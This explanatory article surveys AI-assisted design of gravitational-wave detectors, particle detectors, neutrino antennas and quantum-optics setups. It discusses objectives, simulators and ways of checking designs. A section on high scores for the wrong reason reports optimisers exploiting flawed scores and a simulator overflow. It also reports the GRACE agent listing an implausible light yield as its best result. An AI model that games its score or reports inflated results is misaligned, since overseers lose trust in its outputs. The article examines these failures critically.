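Measuring the mixture removes the radiation-pressure noise. If K = 3, and X and Y each have a noise power of 1, measuring the phase alone gives a noise power of 1 + 9 = 10, while the mixture gives 1 for the same signal. The mirror still shakes as much as before, but the shaking no longer adds noise that could be mistaken for a gravitational wave. A detector can therefore get below the standard quantum limit, which is derived by assuming that the two kinds of noise are independent.

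The right mixture varies with frequency because K gets larger at lower frequencies. The filter cavity shifts the phase of low-frequency and high-frequency signals by different amounts, so a detector with one fixed setting can read approximately the right mixture at every frequency.

Krenn and colleagues tested this explanation in the simulator. They introduced amplitude fluctuations and found that very little of them reached the readout at any frequency. The quantum noise also stayed finite towards zero frequency, whereas Voyager's keeps growing. The one difference from the known method was that the design sent a small part of the light from the filter cavity back into the interferometer. This improved the sensitivity at 30 hertz by a factor of 1.4 compared with a fully closed filter cavity.

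Quanta Magazine adds that nobody had pursued the Russian ideas experimentally. If the theory was variational readout, however, a related approach from the same 2001 paper is already in use. Since 2023, LIGO has passed squeezed light through a filter cavity before it enters the interferometer, whereas the program put the filter at the output.

Adhikari's group has also published a different explanation of the general-purpose design on its web page. There the group attributes the improvement to cavities whose effects on different frequencies partly cancel, which widens the range the detector can sense. The paper's explanation is more convincing because it includes calculations for the simplified design, and the web page has none.

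### Mirrors that weigh ten grams

The simplified supernova design uses radiation pressure to strengthen the signal. Light leaving the corner beam splitter enters a ring of mirrors containing a 17-metre cavity whose mirrors weigh only 10 grams each. A given force moves a 10-gram mirror 20,000 times as far as a 200-kilogram mirror, the heaviest allowed.

In a suitably adjusted cavity, light can act as a spring. When the mirror moves one way, more light builds up and pushes it back, and when it moves the other way, the push weakens. Like a mechanical spring, this optical spring has a natural frequency at which a small push causes a large movement. The program set this frequency so that the resonance would amplify the supernova signal.

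The physicists again checked the explanation by changing the simulation, making all the mirrors infinitely heavy so that light could not move them. Comparing the two cases showed that radiation pressure amplified the signal about a thousandfold and the quantum noise by much less. Physicists already knew about optical springs in LIGO's standard layout, partly from work by Braginsky and Khalili in Moscow in 1999, so Adhikari's remark about Russian theory could also refer to that work. Krenn and colleagues describe the program's version as a new generalisation.

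The design for neutron-star mergers also has a short cavity with 10-gram mirrors. Krenn and colleagues call this design the least intuitive of the three they explain in detail. One of its lasers enters through a mirror at the end of the interferometer instead of through an arm. To get a layout simple enough to explain, the physicists accepted half the sensitivity of the program's record-setting original design. Their explanation therefore covers only the simplified version, and the parts they removed may include whatever made the original twice as sensitive.

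### What remains unexplained or unbuilt

The paper explains three of the 59 designs in detail. Others share some of the same features, such as the side-lit arms, so they are partly understood. But *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe*, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's announcement of the work, describes many of the program's tricks as "completely alien" to the researchers. In *Towards an Artificial Muse for new ideas in Physics*, a set of slides for a talk, Krenn (2025) sounded more confident, saying that such programs present their solutions in a form from which people can learn new concepts. The detector project supports this for a few designs that specialists spent months studying. In a more recent talk, *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn argue that physicists will need new analysis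 tools to understand and use the rest.

Nobody has built any of the designs, as Caltech Experimental Gravity states, so all the gains are predictions, and they depend on which noise the simulation includes. The main comparison with Voyager covers quantum noise and fluctuations in the lasers' frequency and intensity. It leaves out thermal noise, which Krenn and colleagues calculated separately.

That calculation showed that heat in the mirror coatings produced unacceptable noise in the simplified designs with very short cavities. The physicists raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. A longer cavity allows a wider beam, which averages over more of the vibrating surface. Even so, the general-purpose design can't deliver its full low-frequency improvement without better coatings. Caltech Experimental Gravity gives a more optimistic assessment,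 with thermal noise below quantum noise in all three designs.

Manufacturing errors also matter. Krenn and colleagues changed the mirrors, masses and distances by up to 1 per cent and then readjusted the lasers and squeezed light, as operators of a real detector would. For most parts, this recovered most of the lost sensitivity, but a few parts must be made very accurately. The score did not account for robustness, the difficulty of keeping every mirror aligned, or the risk that intense light would set the mirrors vibrating. These omissions are especially important for 10-gram mirrors in powerful beams.

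An AI design that beats Voyager doesn't necessarily beat the best current human ideas, because human designs have also improved. In *Bidirectional Internal Squeezing for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, Vermeulen, Koca and McCuller (2026) propose squeezing light inside the interferometer as it travels in both directions. They calculate that this reaches the lowest known bound on the quantum noise caused by internal losses.

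### Faster simulators and later searches

The original search was slow mainly because its simulator, Finesse, can't calculate the slope of the score directly. Instead, the program has to change each setting slightly and rerun the simulation each time. With 169 settings and 1.2 seconds per run, one step of gradient descent takes 170 runs, or about 3.4 minutes.

Krenn's group has since worked on this problem in two ways. One is *Differometor*, a simulator modelled on Finesse that the Artificial Scientist Lab released in 2025. It calculates all the slopes automatically, and on a graphics processor it can optimise a design up to 160 times as fast as Finesse can on an ordinary processor.

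The other approach replaces most simulations with a neural network that has learned to predict their results. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a million random designs, fewer than 5 per cent of which met the power limits. They used the network to optimise 200,000 designs at once, checked a million results with Finesse and added these to the training data. After five rounds, the best three-by-three design had a noise level about 200 times lower than that of the best design Finesse alone found in five days. The network took about 26 hours, using additional graphics processors. For the smallest grid, with only 29 settings, Finesse alone found the better design.

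The method's speed hasn't yet led to a better detector. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues fixed the grid and the orientation of its beam splitters, and left out squeezed light. They acknowledge that these choices limit the method to rediscovering known designs for now.

Other groups have started to work on the search itself. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) introduces IfoScout, which combines gradient-based tuning with learning from rewards so that it can also handle discrete choices, such as materials. In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) used agents (language models that plan steps and run tools by themselves) to improve the search for good settings. People supplied eight layouts based on the three-by-three grid. The agents developed a procedure that narrows 64 earlier designs to eight, then two, then one. They also developed a modified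 optimiser to complete the search.

The final error score averaged 0.204 over the eight layouts, compared with 0.452 for the best standard optimiser. Most of the improvement came from the agents' choice of starting points, since a standard optimiser given the same starting points scored 0.256. In one case the optimised settings reduced three branches of the interferometer almost to nothing, which left a simpler detector. So even a search over settings can change the effective layout if the template is general enough.

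### Rediscovery as a check

One way to test such a program without a finished detector is to check whether it rediscovers known techniques. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, Urania's designs contained many such techniques. Krenn and colleagues had not given the program a list of them, and many searches began with random settings. When such a search finds an optical spring or a filter cavity, that is evidence that the simulator, the score and the search method work properly together.

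Krenn's group used the same check in microscopy. XLuminA, a program that Rodríguez, Arlt and colleagues presented in *Nature Communications* in 2024, searches for microscope designs that can show details finer than the usual limit set by the wavelength of light. It first recovered known techniques and then proposed a new one. If it had failed to find the known techniques, there would have been little reason to trust the new one.

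The check is weaker than it may look. People choose the parts and the template, and they usually make sure that these allow the known solutions. Krenn and colleagues, for example, confirmed that their grid could represent Voyager. Success then shows that the program can find a good design where people know one exists. The check also tests the simulator only on familiar devices, and a simulator that is accurate for these may leave out an effect that matters in a ring with 10-gram mirrors. Testing for such an effect would take hardware, and Adhikari's group has suggested a small prototype in Caltech's 40-metre interferometer laboratory.

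## Particle detectors and antennas: putting the purpose of an experiment into a formula

The gravitational-wave search had a simple goal, low noise in a chosen band, but large particle detectors have no single goal. ATLAS and CMS, the two general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), record collisions for hundreds of different measurements, some of which physicists think of only after the detector is running. The designers also have to stay within a budget, fit everything into an underground cavern and choose parts that will survive years of radiation. A quantum optics group can compare a design's output with a target state, but a detector group first has to decide how much to value better measurements of one particle relative to those of another.

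The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) divides a detector's score into simulation, reconstruction, analysis and cost. The simulation predicts the raw signals, reconstruction software turns them into particle tracks and energies, and the analysis extracts a physical result. Fully simulating one candidate design with Geant4, the standard program for tracking particles through matter, typically takes hours to days of processor time, so physicists have usually varied a few dimensions by hand and left the rest fixed.

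### MODE's plan to optimise the whole instrument

The MODE collaboration, an international group of physicists and computer scientists, wants to optimise all of these components together. *Toward the End-to-End Optimization of Particle Physics Instruments with Differentiable Programming* (Dorigo, Giammanco and colleagues, 2022) sets out its plan. Lukas Heinrich, a co-author, later co-wrote the review in *Nature*. Dorigo and colleagues point out that detector designers rely on rules that have worked before, such as measuring a charged particle's momentum in gas or light material before dense material stops it, building in redundancy, and spacing layers evenly. They doubt that these rules will still be the best for future detectors.

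An objective function for a detector has to include a guess about software that nobody has written yet. After the LHC's next upgrade, about 200 collisions will overlap each time two bunches of protons cross, and standard track-finding programs will perform poorly. If neural networks replace them, a detector designed for the old programs may be the wrong shape for the new ones.

MODE uses gradient descent through the whole chain, from the geometry to the final measurement. This is difficult because particles interact with matter at random. No formula gives the probability of the data for a given design, so physicists can only simulate examples. Dorigo and colleagues describe two ways to get gradients anyway, which are to write a simulator that calculates them or to train a neural network to imitate the simulator. Krenn's group later used both for gravitational-wave detectors.

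The program then multiplies the slopes along the chain. Suppose a crystal of thickness t centimetres yields 100t units of light, and the energy error in per cent is 20 divided by the square root of the light. At t = 1 the light is 100 units and the error is 2 per cent. Light increases by 100 units per centimetre, and the error falls here at a rate of 0.01 percentage points per unit of light, so it falls at a rate of 1 percentage point per centimetre. The program can calculate such slopes for thousands of dimensions at once. Whether it should make the crystal thicker also depends on the price of crystal.

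Dorigo and colleagues concede that writing an objective for a multi-purpose detector may look impossible, since the relative value of different scientific goals is arbitrary. But they argue that collaborations already do something similar when they agree on a trigger menu. An LHC detector can't store every collision, so its physicists list the types of event to keep and assign each a share of the available capacity. Trigger menus show that thousands of physicists can agree on weights when they have to. However, a collaboration can revise its trigger menu from year to year, while it has to keep the same magnet for decades. Dorigo and colleagues also suggest writing several objective functions for different points of view, and they expect the results to guide designers towards good regions of the design space, not to give a final answer. In 2022 they doubted that anyone had the resources to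 optimise a detector the size of ATLAS or CMS.

### How much precision is worth

A small example shows why the choice of weights matters. Design A measures energy with an error of 2 per cent and costs 10 units. Design B has an error of 3 per cent and costs 4. The program minimises

error + λ × cost

where λ is the number of percentage points of error that people would accept to save one unit of cost. At λ = 0.1, A scores 2 + 1 = 3.0 and B scores 3 + 0.4 = 3.4, so A wins. At λ = 0.3, A scores 5.0 and B scores 4.2, so B wins. The two are equal when 2 + 10λ = 3 + 4λ, which gives λ = 1/6. Both designs obey the same physics and the simulator may be perfect, but neither determines λ.

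The form of the score can exclude a sensible design whatever weight people choose. Design C, for example, has an error of 2.4 per cent and a cost of 8. It beats A only if λ is above 0.2, and it beats B only if λ is below 0.15. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so this formula never selects C. Yet a group with a budget of 8 units would want C, since A is too expensive and B is less precise.

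Some groups avoid this by computing the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot get better in one respect without getting worse in another. A, B and C are all on it. *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* does this for an imaging system, in which detector panels record what is inside a volume. The optimiser minimised both panel area and exposure time while keeping image quality above a minimum. Longer exposures allowed only slightly smaller panels. Knowing this, a user can choose a short exposure without deciding how much an hour is worth.

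Another way is to fix the scientific result and minimise the cost. *The Price of Discovery* (2026) does so for detectors of axions, hypothetical particles that may make up dark matter. For each sensitivity target, its software calculates how strong the magnet must be, how much energy the magnet stores and how much the detector costs. Some theories predict how strongly axions should interact, which can suggest a target. A general-purpose collider detector has no equivalent target.

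A crystal detector study from April 2026, *Agentic AI Detector Co-design and Optimization in Vertically Integrated Differentiable Full Simulations*, combines performance and price in one formula. The workflow has eleven parameters: five that the builders must fix before construction, two for digitising the signals and four for fitting them. The score for the geometry is

SNR/(C/100 million dollars)^0.35

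where C is the modelled cost of crystals and electronics. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the average energy that the software groups into a cluster, divided by the square root of the number of hits. Events without a valid cluster count as zero, and the software must find a cluster in at least 99 per cent of events.

The exponent 0.35 has the same role as λ, and the study states openly that it reflects a preference. Doubling the cost divides the score by 2^0.35, or 1.27, so a detector that costs twice as much needs a signal-to-noise ratio at least 27 per cent higher to score as well. Suppose a 200 million dollar detector has a ratio 20 per cent higher than a 100 million dollar one. The cheaper detector scores higher at an exponent of 0.35, the more expensive one scores higher at 0.2, and they score the same at about 0.26. A funding agency and a physicist could easily disagree about the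 exponent by enough to change which detector scores higher.

If the simulator assumes that nothing breaks, the score also leaves out durability, and redundant parts count as waste. Suppose a second sensor layer reduces the error from 3.0 to 2.9 per cent and costs one unit. At λ = 0.2 the program removes it, because a gain of 0.1 doesn't justify a penalty of 0.2. But if each layer has a 10 per cent chance of failing during the experiment, and the error rises to 10 per cent when no layer works, the second layer is worth keeping, because the expected error is 3.7 per cent with one layer and about 3.0 with two.

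### GRACE: detector changes from a prompt or a paper

GRACE, the software agent that Hill and Ryoo presented in early 2026, chooses some of its own measures of performance. It takes a description in ordinary language or a published paper about an existing experiment. A language model extracts the geometry, plans the steps, runs simulations and writes a report. GRACE can start with fast approximate simulations and move to full ones that need up to 500 times as much computation. A separate module checks the results against textbook physics, for example that a detector doesn't register more photons than the particle produced.

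Hill and Ryoo tested GRACE on two written prompts. One asked for a detector that identifies muons, heavier relatives of the electron, and stops pions. Thick iron lets muons through but stops most pions, which collide with atomic nuclei much more readily. The prompt suggested four iron layers, each 20 centimetres thick, alternating with scintillator, a material that emits light when particles cross it. GRACE compared this design with a cylindrical one and with one that had 30-centimetre layers.

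| Design | Muon energy resolution (lower is better) | Pion rejection factor (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, 20 cm layers | 0.16 | 1.7 |
| Cylindrical, 20 cm layers | 0.30 | 4.1 |
| Flat, 30 cm layers | 0.46 | 12.8 |

The thicker iron rejected pions 7.4 times as well, but the muon resolution was 2.9 times worse. A hand calculation gives a gain in pion rejection of roughly this size. The extra 40 centimetres of iron are 2.4 times the average distance a pion travels before a nuclear collision, so the number of pions that cross it without colliding should fall by a factor of about e^2.4, or 11. Debris from collisions can still get through, which would reduce the gain.

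Which design is better in GRACE's simulations depends on how much weight resolution gets relative to rejection. If the score is the rejection factor divided by the resolution raised to the power k, the thick design scores higher when k is below about 1.9, and the thin one does when k is above that. None of the three designs reached the rejection factor of 100 that appears as a target in the agent's own plots.

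The other prompt was for a calorimeter, a detector that absorbs a particle and measures its energy. GRACE compared three crystals, chose lead tungstate, and reported that dividing it into towers that point at the source of the particles improved the average energy resolution by 38.7 per cent, from 2.26 to 1.38 per cent. But the published resolutions for the undivided block at the three test energies, 3.30, 1.49 and 0.95 per cent, average 1.91 per cent, not 2.26, which reduces the improvement to 28 per cent. At the highest energy the towers were worse than the block, at 1.31 per cent compared with 0.95. Whether towers are better therefore depends on which energies matter to the experiment, which a single average doesn't show.

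### GRACE's redesigns of two real experiments

Hill and Ryoo then gave GRACE papers about two liquid-argon detectors, in which particles produce flashes of light. DarkSide-50 searched for dark matter, and ProtoDUNE-SP was a prototype for a large neutrino experiment. The agent had to extract each detector's design without using its measured performance, simulate it and suggest improvements. This tested whether the agent would find the upgrades that the collaborations later chose.

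GRACE suggested more light sensors for both detectors. The successor to DarkSide-50 has far more sensor area, so Hill and Ryoo describe the proposal as aligned with the real upgrade. This is weak evidence of design ability, because GRACE had no model of cost, which amounts to setting λ to zero, and adding sensors is nearly always an improvement when they are free. The real upgrade also replaced the sensors with a different technology, which GRACE did not propose. Hill and Ryoo acknowledge both limits and write that the suggestions follow well-understood principles. They also report no cases in which GRACE's advice differed from what the collaborations did.

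The simulated detectors differed greatly from the real ones. GRACE's version of DarkSide-50 had 75 sensors instead of 38, but it registered only about 1,480 photoelectrons (detected photons) per million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, roughly a fifth of the real detector's 8,000 or so. For ProtoDUNE-SP, the simulation gave 653 per MeV, about 340 times the measured 1.9. GRACE could not notice these errors because it was instructed not to compare its results with the measured ones.

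The largest gain GRACE reported was a 204 per cent increase in DarkSide-50's light yield at 5 MeV, after it raised the number of sensors from 75 to 100. A third more sensors should collect roughly a third more light. Hill and Ryoo suggest that the extra sensors might recover photons lost at the edges of the detector, especially in high-energy events. But a photon's chance of reaching a sensor doesn't depend on how many other photons the particle produced, and the original design had almost the same yield per MeV at every energy. An error in the simulation or its analysis is more likely. For ProtoDUNE-SP, GRACE predicted 33 per cent more light from 33 per cent more sensors, but it got this figure by scaling, not by fully simulating the new design.

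### Antennas evolved to detect neutrinos

A smaller instrument can have a score much closer to its purpose. The Askaryan Radio Array (ARA), near the South Pole, searches for neutrinos with energies above about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. These neutrinos interact so rarely that an experiment has to monitor around 100 cubic kilometres of matter to detect one a year. When one interacts in the ice, it creates a shower of particles that move faster than light does in ice and emit a radio pulse. ARA's antennas, placed in narrow boreholes, pick up the pulse.

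The GENETIS project uses evolutionary search to improve these antennas. NASA had already flown a satellite antenna that a program evolved for communication, but Rolla, Machtay and colleagues (2021), in *Using Evolutionary Algorithms to Design Antennas with Greater Sensitivity*, judged antennas only by how well they detected neutrinos. People fixed the layout as two metal cones facing in opposite directions, and the program varied the length, inner radius and opening angle of each cone. The main constraint was the 15-centimetre width of the borehole.

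Commercial software calculated how well each antenna received radio waves from every direction at 60 frequencies. ARA's own simulator, AraSim, then placed 300,000 neutrinos at random in a cylinder of ice with a volume of about 85 cubic kilometres and counted the detections. The score, called the effective volume, is

4π × (volume of ice) × (neutrinos detected)/(neutrinos simulated)

The factor 4π covers all directions in the sky. ARA's existing antenna scored 4.38, which corresponds to about 1,230 detections out of 300,000. The program bred 1,550 antennas, 50 in each of 31 generations. A systematic search would have needed more than 100 million. The program's best antenna scored about 5.25, or roughly 1,475 detections.

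Rolla and colleagues reported an improvement of 22 per cent in 2021. *Using evolutionary algorithms to design antennas with greater sensitivity* (Rolla, Machtay and colleagues, 2023), the version published in *Physical Review D*, reports 11 per cent. The earlier figure was open to doubt because the score is noisy, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck. Repeating the simulation for the same antenna changes the result by about 0.2. If all 1,550 antennas were equally good, the luckiest would still score about 0.7 above their average, and the winner's lead over ARA's antenna was only 0.87.

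The score also left out a loss that matters in practice. When an antenna and its cable are electrically mismatched, some of the signal reflects back instead of reaching the electronics. Rolla and colleagues recalculated one generation with this loss included, after giving each antenna a simple circuit to reduce it. The scores fell by 0.6 on average, but the winner's fell about twice as much, from 5.25 to 4.00. Four other antennas still scored above 4.38, so the original winner was no longer the best under the more realistic calculation. Rolla and colleagues didn't recalculate the score of ARA's own antenna with the loss, so comparing it with the evolved antennas unfairly favors ARA's.

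People could partly explain the winning shape. Its upper cone is 90 centimetres long and almost straight, with an angle of less than one degree. Its lower cone is half as long and flares by about five degrees, whereas ARA's antenna has two matching halves. At higher frequencies, the asymmetry makes the evolved antenna more sensitive to signals from below. This helps because many detectable neutrinos travel downwards and hit the ice beneath the antennas, producing radio waves that travel up towards them. In a simulation with 100 times as many neutrinos, the evolved antenna detected more signals arriving from below at 50 to 80 degrees from the vertical.

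Most of the good antennas also had a nearly straight upper cone and a short lower one, while the upper cone's inner radius could take almost any value. A designer can learn from this which dimensions need care, although Rolla and colleagues did not change the dimensions one at a time to test how much each contributed. Designers already knew the general lesson that an antenna should be most sensitive in the directions the signals come from, but the search added a specific way to achieve this in a narrow hole.

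Later work widened the search. In *Using Genetic Algorithms to Optimize Antenna Designs for Improved Sensitivity*, Machtay, Rolla and Patton (2023) allowed cones with curved sides and began to evolve horn antennas for PUEO, a balloon experiment that observes Antarctic ice from above. They also planned to evolve an antenna's sensitivity pattern directly, without a physical shape, which would show how much improvement any antenna could achieve. *Status of GENETIS* (Connolly, 2024) describes a related project, Nebulous, in which a program assembles antennas from simple shapes and so searches over layouts as well.

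PUEO has since flown with 96 horn antennas that the Toyon Research Company developed. *The design and flight of the Payload for Ultrahigh Energy Observations (PUEO)* (2026) describes many requirements the antennas had to meet besides sensitivity. Each had to perform at least as well as its predecessor, be as small and light as possible, match standard cables, stay rigid, and bolt onto both its neighbours and the balloon's frame. A program that scored designs only by the neutrinos they detect would need most of these requirements added as constraints.

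### High scores for the wrong reason

Some designs satisfy the score without serving its purpose. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a well-known case in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They used evolutionary search to connect transistors on a real circuit board and rewarded circuits whose output oscillated. One successful circuit worked as a radio, picking up and amplifying a signal from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. It scored well because the score depended only on the output, not on where the oscillation came from.

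Lehman and colleagues collected many similar stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one, a program designed virtual creatures that had to move fast, and some grew very tall and fell over. The simulated physics was right, but the score rewarded speed when the researchers wanted walking. In another, the goal was right but the simulator had a flaw. A program had to bring landing aircraft to a stop gently, and it found that a large enough force exceeded the largest number the simulator could store, so the simulator recorded the force as zero and gave a perfect score.

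The remedy depends on whether the simulator or the score failed. A more accurate simulator would have exposed the aircraft error, but the falling creatures would still have scored well. The radio circuit was real hardware, so no simulator was at fault. Rewriting the score would help there, as would moving the circuit to a room without computers.

Physics has milder examples, such as the imaging study in *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems*. The study required a minimum image quality, and the optimiser found small, fast detectors that met it. The researchers later suspected that the minimum was too lenient, or that the score should also reward predictions that rank the regions of the volume in the right order. Because every selected detector had met the minimum, they could see this only by looking at what the detectors produced.

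Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, cite a collection of such stories as evidence that algorithms can inspire scientists. The stories also show that a surprise can easily come from a mistake. They also quote Alan Turing, who wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. MELVIN's ten-level state and GRACE's threefold light yield were both far above what simple reasoning predicted. The ten-level state turned out to be real, but nobody could have known that from how far it exceeded the prediction.

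### Telling a discovery from an error

The easiest test is to simulate the winning design again with new random numbers, which removes the advantage of a lucky score. A rough calculation by hand is also easy. For the DarkSide-50 design, a third more sensors should raise the light yield from about 1,474 to 1,965 photoelectrons per MeV. GRACE reported 4,491, more than twice that. Its checking module is supposed to flag yields that differ from predictions by more than a factor of two, but the final report still listed this one as the best result.

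Programs should also check whether a design lies within the range where the simulator is reliable. The GENETIS team found that its antenna software gave unreliable results for short antennas. Rolla and colleagues state that the shorter cone must be longer than a quarter of the wavelength, but they applied this rule to the whole antenna. At 100 megahertz a quarter of the wavelength is 75 centimetres, and the winning design's lower cone is 45 centimetres long. By the rule as stated, the results for this design are reliable only above about 165 megahertz, although the search used frequencies from 100 megahertz up. The axion software handles this kind of problem better, because it warns users when a calculation has not converged or when the readout may resonate within the range of frequencies being searched.

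A second simulator is a stronger test if different people wrote it and it uses a different method. Such a simulator would be unlikely to contain the same overflow error as the aircraft program. But two simulators can agree because they share an assumption. Another antenna program could confirm how well the GENETIS cones receive radio waves, but if both programs' results go into AraSim, any mistake in its model of the ice will affect both. Machtay and colleagues note that Antarctic ice can rotate the polarisation of radio waves on the way to the detector. ARA's other type of antenna, which receives horizontally polarised waves, may therefore be more important than physicists had thought.

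Tolerance tests change each dimension slightly and measure how quickly the score falls. Suppose a design scores S₀/(1 + (δ/w)²) when its size is wrong by δ, where w is the error that halves the score. Design X has S₀ = 10 and w = 0.1 per cent, and design Y has S₀ = 6 and w = 5 per cent. With perfect manufacturing, X scores 10 and Y scores 6. With an error of half a per cent, X falls to 0.4 and Y only to 5.9. A very narrow peak can come from a real resonance or a flaw in the simulator, but either way a workshop may be unable to build the design. If people know the factory's accuracy in advance, they can include it in the score by averaging over many slightly wrong copies of each design.

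Only hardware can reveal an effect that every simulator leaves out. A scale model can be enough, since a half-size antenna tested at twice the frequency behaves almost like the original, apart from losses in the metal. Rolla and colleagues planned to print their best antenna and compare its measured response with the simulated one. In September 2024 Connolly reported that the team was building a prototype. Laboratory tests can measure how well the prototype receives signals from each direction and how much of the signal it reflects, which would settle the doubts about the short cone and the mismatch. Estimating how many neutrinos it would detect still requires a simulation of the ice. The team decided that it would lower an evolved antenna into the ice only if the design doubled the sensitivity of the existing one.

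## Language models that write the general rule as computer code

The GENETIS team learned which dimensions of an antenna need care by comparing many good designs. Quantum physicists who want a general rule also have to compare designs. After a search gives them a setup for four photons, they have to run it again for six and eight, then look for what the setups have in common. The search gets much slower with each larger size. Finding the common pattern can take as long as it did with MELVIN's designs, and Krenn says in the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) that his group didn't always succeed.

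In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026), Arlt, Duan and colleagues trained a language model to write the general rule as a short Python program. A variable N in the program sets the size of the setup, with four photons for N = 0, six for N = 1, and so on. Arlt and colleagues call this a meta-solution, meaning a program that generates the right design for every member of a family of problems. They compare it to instructions for drawing a polygon. "Draw a line, turn by 360/n degrees, and repeat n times" works for a triangle, a square or a shape with 100 sides.

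### Training on random programs

To train such a model, the team needed millions of families of quantum states together with the programs that generate them. Finding the program for a given family is hard, but it is easy to simulate what a program produces, so the team generated random programs and calculated their states. Other researchers had used the same method in calculus, differentiating random functions and training a model to recover each function from its derivative.

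*Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Sequence-to-Sequence Transformers*, the documentation for Arlt, Duan and colleagues' software, describes how they made the programs. Each line places one photon-pair source between two paths, which it identifies by simple formulas such as 3 + 2N. It also gives the level of each photon and a weight of 1 or −1. Some lines are in a loop that runs N times.

The team first generated skeletons, which contain only the path formulas. For N = 0, 1 and 2, every formula had to point to an existing path, no source could join a path to itself, and every source had to belong to at least one perfect matching. So few random skeletons passed these tests that the team stopped at about 200,000 and used each one an average of about 280 times, with different random levels and weights. This produced 56 million programs and took about 50,000 processor-hours.

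For each program, the team simulated the states for N = 0, 1 and 2. The model learned to recover the program from these three states, written as text. Most of the families probably have no physical significance. In one published example, the three states have four, one and five terms.

The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, but it is small, with about 133 million adjustable parameters. It trained only on these random pairs of states and programs.

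### From three states to a tested program

A person gives the model the first three states of a family, but not the family's name or formula. The model then writes a program piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from the most likely options, so it writes different programs for the same input. The team ran it for four hours per family on one graphics processor, which produced between 800 and 2,500 programs.

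Other software ran each program for N = 0 to 4, simulated the five setups and calculated their fidelities. The first three sizes test whether the program fits the examples. The last two, with 10 and 12 photons, test whether it continues the pattern, because the model had never received states that large, even in training. The team kept the program that was correct for the most consecutive sizes.

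Arlt and colleagues tried 20 families, all of which physicists had studied for other reasons, such as their use in quantum communication.

| Sizes the best program got right | Families | Families with a rule known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 6 | 4 |
| Four, six and eight photons | 6 | 0 |
| Four and six photons | 4 | 0 |
| Four photons | 4 | 0 |

The four families with known rules, which include the GHZ and W states, served as a check on the method. Of the 16 families without a known rule, the model solved two. Gragera Garcés (2026), in *Meta-design*, adds that for one family that already had a rule, the model also found a second rule based on a different experimental strategy. Nobody has built any of the setups yet.

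One of the new solutions is for "spin-½" states, in which no two neighbouring particles are both in level 1. For three particles, the allowed terms are |000⟩, |001⟩, |010⟩, |100⟩ and |101⟩. Four particles have eight allowed terms, and five have 13. Rows of highly excited atoms behave this way because each excited atom prevents its neighbours from being excited, but nobody had a general recipe for making these states with photons. The setups need extra photons that always end up in level 0, one in the smallest setup and three in the eight-photon one.

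### The GHZ family in full

The following program, adapted from a sample in the software's documentation, generates setups for GHZ states with two levels. Each `source` line places a source that emits one photon into each of two numbered paths, with both photons in the given level.

```
source(0, 2*N+3, level=0)
source(2*N+1, 2*N+2, level=0)
source(0, 2*N+2, level=1)
source(1, 2*N+3, level=1)
for i in range(N):
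    source(2*i+1, 2*i+2, level=0)
    source(2*i+2, 2*i+3, level=1)
```

For N = 0 the loop doesn't run, so the setup has four sources. For N = 1 it runs once, with i = 0, and adds two more.

| | Four photons (N = 0) | Six photons (N = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sources in level 0 | 0–3, 1–2 | 0–5, 1–2, 3–4 |
| Sources in level 1 | 0–2, 1–3 | 0–4, 1–5, 2–3 |

Following the sources from path to path gives 0–3–1–2–0 for four photons and 0–5–1–2–3–4–0 for six. Both are rings that pass through every path once, and the levels alternate around each ring.

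The ring explains why the setup works. In a successful run, each path gets exactly one photon, so two neighbouring sources can't both fire. The sources that fire must be every second one around the ring, which means either all those in level 0 or all those in level 1. For six photons, the result is

(|000000⟩ + |111111⟩)/√2

The program also shows that this holds for every size. The loop joins paths 1 to 2N + 1 in a chain, and the first four lines close the chain into a ring through paths 2N + 2, 0 and 2N + 3. Each pass through the loop makes the ring two paths longer. A reader can therefore be sure that the design works for 100 photons, even though nobody could check this by listing all the possible matchings.

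### Using the ring for one of the new families

The second new solution was for the ground states of the Majumdar–Ghosh model, which describes a chain of tiny magnets called spins. Neighbouring spins can form a pair in the state |01⟩ − |10⟩. If four spins form a ring, there are two ways to pair up neighbours: 1–2 with 3–4, or 2–3 with 4–1. Adding the two possibilities gives, apart from an overall factor,

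2|0101⟩ + 2|1010⟩ − |0011⟩ − |0110⟩ − |1001⟩ − |1100⟩

This is the four-photon target that Arlt and colleagues gave the model. Someone who has understood the GHZ program can see how to make it. The paths form a ring, with two sources between each pair of neighbours. One emits |01⟩ with weight 1 and the other emits |10⟩ with weight −1. As before, post-selection leaves only the two ways of pairing neighbours. A six-path ring built the same way produces all 12 terms of the six-photon target, with the right signs.

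This derivation starts from the target states, and the model's program may place the sources differently. But it shows that a pattern taken from one program can lead a person to a design for another family of states. Nobody had a rule for these states, but a person could find one without a machine after thinking of them as two pairings on a ring.

### Programs that fit the examples but miss the rule

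In the documentation's original sample, the last line of the GHZ program joined paths 3i + 2 and i + 3, whereas the corrected line joins 2i + 2 and 2i + 3.

| Value of i | Original line | Corrected line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| 1 | 5–4 | 4–5 |
| 2 | 8–5 | 6–7 |

The two versions agree until i = 2, which the loop first reaches in the ten-photon setup, so the original program is perfect for all three examples. At ten photons, the ring breaks, the term with every photon in level 1 disappears, and the fidelity falls to 0.5. The drop in fidelity shows that something is wrong, but a person who knows about the ring can find the faulty line and fix it.

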